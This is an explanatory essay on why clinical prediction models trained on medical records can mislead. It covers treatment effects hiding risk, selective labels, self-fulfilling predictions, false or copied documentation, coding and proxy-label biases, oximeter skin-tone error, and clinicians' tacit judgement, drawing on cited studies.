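When treatment hides the danger of a disease, it mainly affects models that predict what will happen to a patient. Models that only name the disease are less affected, because treatment cannot change which disease the patient arrived with. Inpatient risk scores are more affected, yet hospitals use them far more than diagnostic models. These scores may do little harm because staff mostly act on high scores, whereas in the asthma example the harm comes from a low score that leads to less care.

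Diagnostic models have a related problem called selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for the patients whom clinicians chose to test or treat. For example, a hospital has a record of which patients had a blocked artery only if someone examined their arteries. The Pittsburgh project had the same problem because its database included no patients treated at home. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that their model assumed low-risk inpatients would do just as well as outpatients, and they planned to check this with data on both groups.

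Testing for heart attacks is a well-studied example. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used the records of 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a test for a blocked artery after 2.9% of the visits, either a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works hard, or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. The researchers counted a test as positive if doctors then opened or bypassed a blockage, which happened after 14.6% of the tests.

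They trained a model, mainly on tested patients, to predict a positive test from 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived. The model worked well on tested patients they had held back from training. About 1% of tests were positive in the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, and 55% in the tenth with the highest.

The predictions for untested patients were much too high. They implied 2,738 positive results among the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, about ten times the 266 that testing had found. The doctors had information that the model lacked, such as the patient's appearance and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added the tracing for the patients who had one on file, the estimated risk fell for 97.5% of them. Selective labels made the untested patients' risk look higher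 than it was, the opposite of the effect that treatment had for the asthma patients.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the model's estimates only to pick out groups of patients who might have needed a test, not as proof that the doctors had been wrong. They then looked at what happened to those patients over the next 30 days. An untreated blockage often leads to death or to a later diagnosis of heart damage or a dangerous heart rhythm. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the chance of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients, so the doctors were right not to test most of them. But it was 8.26% in the group with the highest predicted risk, which made up less than 1% of the untested.

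Doctors might have recognised the danger in these cases and judged the patients too frail for treatment. To test this, the researchers looked at untested high-risk patients who had not had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. It seems that nobody had suspected a heart problem in these patients, yet their rate was still 4.3%.

The strongest evidence comes from comparing the hospital's shifts. Some triage teams sent more patients for testing than others, and which team a patient saw depended largely on when they arrived. Patients overall did no better on the shifts that tested most, but among those with the highest predicted risk, the death rate over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points lower, a drop of roughly a third. Doctors also tested too many low-risk patients. The researchers estimated that 62% of the tests cost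 more than $150,000 for each year of life they saved.

The evidence that under-testing occurred is much stronger than the evidence for how much there was. Depending on the assumptions, the hospital should have added tests equal to between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number it already did. The comparison of shifts also provides no information about patients whom no team would have tested. The researchers repeated the work on 4.4 million visits by patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and again found both too much testing and too little, but those data had no ECGs or shift times.

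The study shows that developers can work around selective labels if there is other evidence of what happened to untested patients. A missed heart attack often leads to death or a return visit within weeks. A slow-growing cancer might produce no such evidence for years, and a patient who went to another hospital would disappear from the data.

### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

A model that influences treatment also influences the outcomes its developers later use to judge it. In the asthma example, someone monitoring the model would notice a problem. Once the hospital had moved the asthma patients to ordinary wards, the group with the lower predicted risk would die at twice the rate of the other, and the model's AUC would fall from 0.59 to 0.40. In other cases, a harmful model appears to perform better after the hospital starts using it.

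van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients, because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts survival for six months from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so it stops treating them and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients whom it helped most.

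Suppose that with radiotherapy, 600 of 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours and 400 of 1,000 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months, and the model has an AUC of 0.60. Without radiotherapy, 600 of the patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, but 200 of those with fast-growing tumours do. The model then separates survivors from non-survivors better, and its AUC rises to 0.71, although 200 more patients have died.

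van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after a hospital begins to act on it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before. They proved that a model can be both. Suppose that a hospital used to treat everyone, that it now treats only patients with a good outlook, and that the treatment helps everyone at least a little. Then the AUC cannot fall, and the patients who lose the treatment are worse off. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

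A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If nurses and doctors respond with fluids and drugs, they may prevent the drop, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. A hospital that judged the model by accuracy alone might switch it off even though it was saving lives.

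Another common check is whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model in their setting is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has made no difference to patients' outcomes, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment had no effect.

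These proofs cover a case deliberately simpler than real hospitals, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The radiotherapy example is not a report of actual harm, but doctors do use predictions in this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that would probably be futile.

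Retraining the model on new data can make the problem worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that patients with less than a 10% chance of survival should not be connected to a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so doctors withhold the machine and the patients die. When the developers retrain the model on these deaths, its estimate falls to 0%. Even if the machine improves in the meantime, no such patient will be connected to it, so the model's data will never include the better results.

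A prediction can block learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction of death was right, but the death is not evidence that it was. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This would leave less data to learn from, and developers would have to know which outcomes had been influenced.

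### Readable models, causal methods and randomised trials

Caruana and colleagues propose building models that people can read. They reanalysed the data on the 14,199 pneumonia patients with a method that draws a graph of risk for each finding, plus a few for pairs of findings, and adds up the results. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a standard method that is much harder to interpret. The graphs immediately showed the asthma pattern. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, probably for similar reasons. The original researchers had not noticed these two patterns. Doctors can delete or redraw such graphs.

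Inspecting a model exposes a false pattern only if somebody recognises the pattern as wrong. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, but they would miss a false pattern that fits medical expectations or concerns something they know little about. Inspection also gets harder as models grow. The pneumonia model had 56 graphs, while one that Caruana and colleagues built to predict return visits to hospital had more than 4,000.

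A faulty graph is also harder to correct than to spot. If the developers deleted the asthma graph in the worked example, the model would give asthma patients an average risk, when their risk under ordinary care is twice that of the others. The correct figure has to come from a source other than the data. If the developers retrain the model without asthma, related findings such as wheezing may reproduce part of the false pattern.

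Causal methods try to estimate the risk under a stated treatment, which is the right-hand side of the formula. In the simplest version, the developer finds patients with the same recorded findings who received different treatments and compares their outcomes to predict what each treatment would do for a new patient. This works only if some patients with each set of findings received each treatment, which was not true of the asthma patients in the worked example.

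The record must also contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors send the patients who look worst to intensive care, and nobody records how they look. Among patients with identical records, those in intensive care will die more often, and the method will make intensive care appear harmful. A developer cannot tell from the record alone whether this has happened. Data from randomised trials avoid the problem, because chance decides who gets the treatment, but the trials must be large and record each patient in detail.

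The most direct check is a randomised trial of the model. Researchers choose at random which wards, hospitals or doctors get the model, then compare what happens to patients in the two groups. The trial requires no assumptions about why doctors chose particular treatments, and it measures patients' health instead of the model's accuracy. Cooper and colleagues recommended randomised trials for the pneumonia models in 1997.

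Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients, the treatments or the model itself may have changed. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a result from one medical centre may not hold in another. A cheaper option is to compare patients' outcomes before and after a hospital starts using a model, but this cannot separate the model's effects from those of other changes over the same period.

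## Records that say something other than what happened

In the asthma example, the recorded deaths were real, and the program went wrong because treatment had changed the outcomes. Other entries in medical records are false from the start or become false later. A doctor may sign a note describing an examination that never took place, or a hospital may choose a diagnosis code partly for what it pays.

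A record is misleading if an entry differs from what happened, even if nobody meant to deceive, or if several entries together suggest a false conclusion. Misleading records can do more harm than missing entries, because a developer can flag a blank, but a "normal" that nobody checked looks the same as a real one.

### Random and systematic error

Random measurement error is usually a milder problem. A sound blood pressure cuff may read a few points high on one patient and a few points low on the next, but these errors tend to cancel out over many patients. Systematic errors run in the same direction every time, or every time for a particular group of patients.

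Suppose every reading is off by a fixed amount $b$, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The typical error in the average of $n$ readings is then

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With a random error of 3 points, the results are as follows.

| Number of readings | Typical error if $b = 0$ | Typical error if $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
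| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

A prediction model behaves in much the same way, because its estimate for a patient is roughly an average over similar past patients. More records reduce the random error but not the systematic error, so the margin of error shrinks around the wrong number.

### Examinations that nobody performed

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared emergency doctors' notes with what the doctors had done. Observers followed nine trainee doctors through 180 patient visits at two American teaching hospitals, made audio recordings and ticked off each step of the physical examination. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time.

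Emergency notes usually list the parts of the body the doctor asked about and those the doctor examined. Half of the notes listed all 14 possible areas of questioning, but recordings of the visits typically supported about five. Observers confirmed 38.5% of the documented areas of questioning and 53.2% of the examinations they could check. The first figure is low partly because many doctors used a stock phrase meaning that all other answers were negative. Without that phrase, it rises to 54.2%.

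The false entries were mostly about things that mattered little to the case. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, the observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. A model that relied on the findings closest to the patient's complaint would therefore be less affected by false entries than the overall figures suggest.

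The study was small. All the doctors came from one training programme, and three others withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose. Most of the observers were students, who may have missed some of the things a doctor does quickly. Possible causes of the discrepancies include US payment rules, which have rewarded longer documentation since 1995, and software that fills in standard text, but Berdahl and colleagues could not measure the effect of either.

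More data would not correct these entries, because they nearly all err towards "normal". Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have swollen glands in the neck, and doctors examine only half of the necks but write "normal" for the rest. The record then shows only 50 of the 100 cases. With a million patients, it would still show only half of the cases. If the doctors had left the field blank instead, the rate among the patients they examined would have been the correct 10%.

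### Notes copied from earlier notes

Doctors and nurses often start a new note by copying an old one. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes on almost 2 million patients at a Pennsylvania health system and found that 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates. A word counted as a duplicate if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes.

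The share of text that was duplicated rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Some of that rise may come from the method, since the collection began in January 2015 and the earliest notes had few previous notes to match. Slightly less than half of the duplicated text came from a different author's note.

Duplicated text is often still true, and some of it, such as a penicillin allergy, belongs in every note. Steinkamp and colleagues did not measure how much of the copied text was wrong, and they regard copying as a sensible response to software that requires a new note for every visit. The risk of error is greatest for things that change. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* points out that staff can copy forward a patient's symptoms and examination findings, which may be out of date by the next visit.

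Copying notes makes one mistake look like several independent observations. Suppose a doctor has a 10% chance of recording the wrong leg for a blood clot. If nine doctors examine the patient independently, the chance that most of their notes are wrong is about 0.1%. If eight of them copy the first doctor's note instead, the chance is 10%.

More notes on the same patient therefore add little. More patients do help with this kind of mistake, because an error about one patient's leg is unrelated to an error about another's. But if outdated text keeps listing pneumonia for three days after it has cleared, a model will learn that pneumonia lasts three days longer than it does, however many patients it learns from.

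### Diagnosis codes that change while patients stay the same

Hospitals assign diagnosis codes to each stay, and developers often use them as labels because they are easy to extract. In the United States, payment for a stay depends on the main diagnosis, and *Diagnostic Coding Intensity among a Pneumonia Inpatient Cohort* explains that recording more secondary diagnoses often brings in more money. Deliberate overcoding is fraud, but many patients can honestly be coded in more than one way.

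Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients with pneumonia, of whom 300 also have sepsis. At first, coders list sepsis as the main diagnosis only for the 100 sickest. Then the insurer starts paying more for sepsis, and the coders list it for 250.

| | Patients coded as sepsis | Deaths | Patients coded as pneumonia | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 30 (30%) | 900 | 55 (6.1%) |
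| After the change | 250 | 45 (18%) | 750 | 40 (5.3%) |

The patients are the same and 85 of them die either way, but sepsis seems to have become two and a half times as common, and the death rate has fallen in both groups. Every percentage would be the same with ten times as many patients.

Something similar happened in England, but because of new guidance for coders rather than a payment rule. In April 2017, the health service's data agency told hospitals to list sepsis first when it occurred with a condition such as pneumonia. Atkin, Pankhurst and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports*, found that admissions with sepsis as the main diagnosis rose from 8,335 in March to 13,470 in April. The annual total rose from 71,400 to 179,760. When the agency left the order to clinical judgement a year later, the monthly figure fell from 14,140 to 11,045.

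Illness does not change as much from one month to the next as the records did when national coding changed. In the first year, the hospital death rate for patients with sepsis as the main diagnosis fell from 17.8% to 16.8%, while some hospitals were reporting that their own sepsis programmes had saved lives. Atkin and colleagues concluded that nobody could separate a single hospital's improvement from the effect of the coding change.

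The evidence on payment itself is less direct. *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome* reports that sepsis codes at one institution rose by 9.7% a year, while the share of patients with bacteria in their blood fell by 6.3% a year and signs of body-wide inflammation did not increase significantly. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* attributes the growth in American sepsis codes to financial incentives and greater awareness of the disease. Trends like these cannot show how much each factor contributed.

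Payment rules may also lead doctors to record a suspected disease as a definite one. English general practices earn money for keeping registers of patients with certain diseases, and codes for suspected disease do not count. Mountain, Gatheral and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diagnostic Quality*, looked at 2,573 diagnoses of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways, and found that doctors had used the code for a suspected case in only 6.4% of them. They suggest that the payment rule may explain this, and that some doctors enter the definite code for a diagnosis that is still provisional.

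### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

A proxy label is a recorded quantity, such as cost or a billing code, that a developer uses in place of what they want to predict. It can mislead even when it is accurate. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

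Researchers compared a program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' actual health. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The program did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

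The bias came from using spending as the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than white patients' care. All of the patients had insurance, but insured patients can still lack transport or time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients have less trust in the health system and face discrimination by doctors. Any program that predicted spending accurately would therefore have understated how ill Black patients were.

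More data would make this worse, if anything. Suppose two patients are equally ill and each needs $10,000 of care, but one receives all of it and the other receives $8,200. A program with little data might give both patients roughly the same score by accident. With unlimited data, it would predict $10,000 and $8,200 exactly, and so rank the second patient lower.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the bias with a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real program probably couldn't achieve that, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a program can only estimate. When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of those above the threshold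 if the model was trained to predict total cost, and 26.7% if it was trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same patients, inputs and training method but changed the label to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

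Health systems adopted the program despite its misleading label. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million Americans a year. The usual accuracy check compared predicted costs with actual costs, so the program passed. This is a problem for the argument from data, which assumes that hospitals avoid unreliable models, because hospitals can only do so if they can tell which models are unreliable.

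### Oxygen readings and skin tone

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining light through a fingertip, and skin pigment absorbs some of that light. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five oximeter models that England's health service had lent to people at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study compared their readings with arterial blood samples from 903 intensive care patients, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity.

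The oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin. Though small, this difference made them miss low oxygen much more often on darker skin. When the blood sample showed an oxygen level of 92% or less, the oximeter still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases, depending on the oximeter model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin. False alarms were less common on darker skin.

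Martin and colleagues tested home devices, not the bedside monitors that supply most hospital records. But *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* study with similar results. Among patients with readings between 92% and 96%, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had a true level below 88%.

The readings also varied a good deal at random. Taking several would reduce this error but not the difference between skin tones. Suppose an oximeter is correct on average for lighter skin and reads 1.5 points high on darker skin, and a tenth of the patients have darker skin. Among patients with a reading of 94%, the true average is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 92.5 = 93.85%. A model that learned this average from ten million patients would still overestimate the oxygen level of patients with darker skin by 1.35 points.

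A developer could correct the error if the record contained each patient's skin tone and enough arterial blood samples. Records are more likely to contain ethnicity, which is a poor substitute for skin tone. Doctors also order arterial samples mainly when they are already worried about a patient, so the labels would be selective. A better instrument would avoid the problem. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study of an oximeter that uses lasers, reports almost no difference by skin tone.

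### Public datasets of unknown origin

Hospital records are private, so many developers use public data instead, including datasets from Kaggle, a website where anyone can upload them. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, and found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. Researchers had used them to build prediction models in 125 published studies. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and 86 review articles had cited the models.

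*'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes two datasets that contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for real medical data. This does not prove that someone invented the patients, but Gibson and colleagues concluded that they could not verify either dataset and that nobody should use them for research or care.

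A third Kaggle dataset, which researchers had used to train a program to detect strokes from photographs of people's faces, was easier to judge. Many of the photographs showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis with a different cause, and others showed film stars, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. Adrian Barnett, one of Gibson's co-authors, told Kaggle that the dataset was scientifically worthless, but it stayed online. Kaggle removed it after a dental journal complained that some of the pictures infringed its copyright (Retraction Watch, *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, 2026).

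Journals had retracted seven articles based on the stroke and diabetes datasets by July 2026, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson works. The stroke dataset was still online later that month. In a new preprint, researchers defended their use of it by saying that more than 100 articles had already used it, a figure they took from Barnett's criticism. Kaggle says that synthetic data are legitimate for testing methods but that nobody should treat them as evidence for medical decisions.

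More rows from such a source would not help. If 5% of the patients in an invented dataset have strokes and the true figure is 1%, a million more rows will bring a model's estimate closer to 5%. Duplicates also inflate test results. Suppose a patient appears twice and the developer sets aside a random fifth of the rows for testing. If one copy lands in the test set, the other has about an 80% chance of being in the training data, so the test partly measures how well the model has memorized its training data.

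Nobody knows how common such datasets are. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether these are unusual. The models built from these datasets are weak evidence of what careful developers can do with hospital records, but they give doctors a good reason to ask where a model's data came from.

### How many wrong labels a model can tolerate

Developers can fairly reply that models often learn well from labels that contain many mistakes. Let $p$ be the true chance that patients with certain findings have a disease. Suppose coders miss a share $m$ of the true cases and wrongly code a share $f$ of the healthy patients. The share of these patients with the code is then

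$$(1 - m)\,p + f\,(1 - p) = f + (1 - m - f)\,p$$

As long as $m$ and $f$ add up to less than 1, this number rises whenever $p$ rises. If coders miss 30% of cases and wrongly record the disease in 2% of healthy patients, true risks of 10% and 20% appear as 8.8% and 15.6%. The estimates are too low, but a model trained on enough patients will still rank patients in the right order.

This works only if the errors are equally common among all kinds of patients. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* reports that hospitals were most likely to code sepsis correctly when doctors had used the word in their notes, which they did more often for severely ill patients and for infections outside the lungs. Suppose the true risk of sepsis is 20% for patients with pneumonia and 10% for patients with an abdominal infection, and that coders miss 60% of the first group's cases and 10% of the second's. The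 recorded rates would be 8% and 9%, so a model trained on these records would rank the two groups in the wrong order, and would do so more consistently if it were trained on more patients.

Even a few errors can distort a result if they are concentrated in one group of patients. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, used 18,715 pneumonia cases from a New York hospital's database to repeat an earlier study in which people had read the patients' charts. The automated version roughly matched the original, and most of the cases were correct. But the patients it classed as healthiest died at almost twice the rate of the next group. Some had arrived so ill that they died in the emergency department before staff could record their symptoms, so the database made them look healthy.

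Stricter criteria for including cases made the results consistent with the original study but removed about 90% of the cases. Hripcsak and colleagues warn that, without the original study for comparison, it would have been hard to know whether to trust either set of results.

They recommend reading a sample of charts by hand, especially those of patients who died or who seem unusually healthy or ill. A random sample of 200 charts is enough to measure an error rate of 30% to within about six percentage points. Reading charts would reveal a wrong diagnosis code, but not an examination that the doctor documented and never performed. Detecting that requires an observer in the room, as in Berdahl and colleagues' study.

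## Tacit judgement: what clinicians notice in person

Even an accurate medical record leaves out much of what a doctor or nurse perceives at the bedside, such as the colour of a patient's face or a long pause before an answer. Defenders of clinical judgement often call this knowledge tacit. People use that word for several different things, which pose different problems for a prediction model, although the defenders often conclude that no program can have tacit knowledge.

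### Polanyi's idea and what people attach to it

Tacit knowledge is skill that a person exercises reliably without being able to state it fully as rules. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, started from the observation in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can ride a bicycle or recognise a familiar face among a thousand others, but they usually cannot explain how.

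In an earlier book, he applied the idea to surgery. An experienced surgeon knows how the organs fit together in three dimensions. Someone could study a thousand thin cross-sections of the body, which together show where every organ is, and still lack this knowledge, because they would have to assemble the slices in their imagination. This describes a medical student's difficulty well, but it is less convincing as a limit on machines, because the software in a CT scanner stacks such slices into a three-dimensional picture.

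Two other things are often called tacit judgement. One is unrecorded information, which a clinician noticed and could have written down but did not, as when a nurse sees that a patient has not eaten his breakfast. The other is fast intuition, a judgement that comes to mind at once, without reasons, and may be right or wrong. Doctors use the word gestalt for an overall impression of how ill a patient is, formed without a scoring rule.

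People probably confuse intuition, tacit skill and unrecorded observations because a single judgement can involve all three. A doctor's intuition may draw on tacit skill, which may in turn draw on observations that nobody wrote down. But a radiologist's skill at spotting tumours is largely tacit, even though the scan and the radiologist's conclusion are both on file.

### Two patients with identical records

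Suppose two 70-year-old men with pneumonia have identical records, including their blood tests and the wording of their notes. An experienced nurse looks in on both and is worried about only one.

A prediction model has to give the two men the same risk, because it calculates the risk from the record. If $f$ is the model and $X_A$ and $X_B$ are the two records, then

$$X_A = X_B \;\Rightarrow\; f(X_A) = f(X_B)$$

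A better algorithm or ten million more records would not separate patients whose records are the same. How much this matters depends on whether the nurse's worry predicts deterioration. Suppose 100 patients share this record, 10 of them will deteriorate, and nurses worry about 20 of the 100.

| | Patients | Deteriorate, if the worry is informative | Deteriorate, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse is worried | 20 | 8 (40%) | 2 (10%) |
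| Nurse is not worried | 80 | 2 (2.5%) | 8 (10%) |

The model gives all 100 patients a risk of 10%, which is correct on average in both cases. If the worry is informative, including it in the model would raise the AUC among these patients from 0.5 to 0.83. If it is not, leaving it out makes the predictions no worse.

If a colleague asks the nurse for a reason, the nurse might say that the man did not touch his breakfast and seemed muddled about what day it was. Neither detail was recorded, but one typed sentence would make the two records different.

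The nurse might instead be unable to explain the worry, except by saying that the man looks like patients who get worse. If such worries usually prove right, the nurse must be seeing or hearing something that distinguishes him from his neighbour, and the skill is tacit. The nurse could still type "worried about this patient", because recording a judgement does not require stating the rule behind it.

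A third possibility is that the nurse is worried because the man resembles a patient who died last week. The worry is then a mistaken intuition, and recording it would only add noise. The nurse might feel equally sure in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare many such worries with what later happened to the patients.

### Why staff do not write these things down

Much of the reason clinicians don't record everything they notice in person is practical. Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol (2019), in *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption*, cite studies in which American physicians spent up to two hours on electronic documentation for every hour with patients. A doctor who is already behind has little reason to add minor observations to the record.

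The software's format is another obstacle, because doctors enter much of their data through fixed fields that have no place for many of the things they know. For example, a doctor can link a drug to the problem it treats, but the software does not capture why the doctor chose it. Colicchio and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that clinicians always seem to know something that the record omits or only partly represents.

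A hunch is also useless for the bills and performance reports that documentation has to support. According to Colicchio and colleagues, software vendors have a separate motive to leave reasoning out, because they fear sharing the liability for a medical error if their system misinterprets that reasoning. The article draws on its authors' experience and others' studies, and does not estimate how much information goes missing.

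An older explanation concerns the nature of diagnosis. Blois (1980), in *Clinical Judgment and Computers*, distinguished judgement from computation and tried to identify the parts of medical care that a computer could perform. Zeng-Treitler and Nelson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Translate Big Data Into Improved Medical Care*, explain the argument using a path from Point A to Point B. At Point A, a patient has just walked in, perhaps complaining of tiredness. Almost any cause is possible, and the difficulty is deciding which of countless facts are relevant. By Point B, the doctor has narrowed the problem to a defined question, such as which type of anaemia the patient has, and a computer can help a great deal.

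Most of what reaches the record is there because someone decided to look for it. Nelson, a physician who worked with Blois on an early diagnostic program, calls medical data "theory laden" because staff gather much of it only when they suspect a particular disease. They also seldom describe a physical examination in enough detail for later analysis. A prediction may therefore depend on an observation that nobody thought to make.

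Blois's path also fits the pattern of adoption. An inpatient risk score works close to Point B, because doctors have already examined the patient and use the score to answer a single question. A program that diagnoses a new complaint starts at Point A.

Recent AI tools have weakened part of this argument. In *Why AI Can't Replace Your Doctor*, the physician Danielle Ofri describes typing in a few details about a patient and receiving suggestions for rarer diagnoses. But she points out that the doctor writes the description, and so has already chosen which facts to mention.

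### Evidence that impressions predict illness

Many doctors rely on their impressions more than on formal scores. In *Use of sepsis-related diagnostic criteria in primary care*, a survey of 206 Dutch general practitioners, 98.1% said they used gut feeling to recognise sepsis and 7.8% said they used qSOFA, a score calculated from breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness.

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, tested whether such feelings are useful in diagnosis. In 2004, general practitioners and community paediatricians in Flanders saw 3,890 children who had been ill for no more than five days. At the end of each visit, before any further tests, the doctors recorded whether the illness seemed serious from the child's history and examination. They also recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was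 wrong, even if they did not know why.

Twenty-one of the children later went into hospital with a serious infection, such as pneumonia or sepsis. The 3,369 children whose illness had not seemed serious are the most informative group, because they included six of the 21. Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with two of those six, and with 44 of the other 3,363. The feeling was 25.5 times as common among the six as among the rest.

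Acting on every such feeling could have caught two missed cases but would also have raised 44 false alarms. With only six cases, the estimate is very imprecise, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 7.9 to 82.

Much of what prompted these feelings was easy to put into words. The strongest contextual factor was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones, which multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by about 36. A receptionist could have recorded that concern. Drowsiness, unusual breathing, weight loss and a history of convulsions also mattered. Still, the recorded factors together explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The rest could be tacit skill, chance or differences between doctors.

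A formula can also include a doctor's judgement without the reasons behind it. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that treats a serious infection as unlikely if the doctor has no gut feeling that something is wrong, the child is not short of breath, the temperature is not above 39.5°C, and the child, if aged 1 to 2½, has no diarrhoea. The rule picked up 97% of serious infections and correctly ruled them out in 87% of the other children.

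Other studies of children are less favourable to gut feeling. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* followed 8,394 children with coughs and chest or throat infections in English general practices. The feeling tended to arise from findings that doctors routinely look for, such as pallor, fast breathing and crackles in the lungs. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, gut feeling did not predict whether a child would come back. It may have been just a summary of those findings. However, when doctors had a gut feeling, they prescribed antibiotics and referred children to hospital more often, and this extra care may have prevented some return visits.

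*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* also found that a clinician's feeling that a child with fever was seriously ill had limited value, especially if the clinician was a trainee. The impression that the child would get better without treatment did predict that there was no serious bacterial infection.

The best-known result for adults concerns sepsis. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack and colleagues, 2024), 59 senior emergency doctors at one American hospital estimated the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100 for critically ill patients, first 15 minutes after arrival and again at 60 minutes. The study covered 2,484 encounters. It excluded patients with injuries or an obvious cause of illness, such as a cardiac arrest or a suspected stroke, according to The SGEM's *More than a feeling* (2024), a review for emergency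 doctors.

Of the patients, 11% left hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis. First10EM's *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis* reports that the doctors' median estimate was 81 for these patients and 8 for the others. The 15-minute estimates had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a machine learning model using the data available by then and 0.66 or 0.67 for four standard scores. Waiting until 60 minutes made little difference.

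These results probably overstate how well the doctors did compared with the machine learning model. The outcome was the discharge diagnosis, which other doctors wrote after reading the emergency notes. If an emergency doctor records a suspicion of sepsis and starts treatment, colleagues may be more likely to keep that diagnosis. The model was also simple and had only minutes of data.

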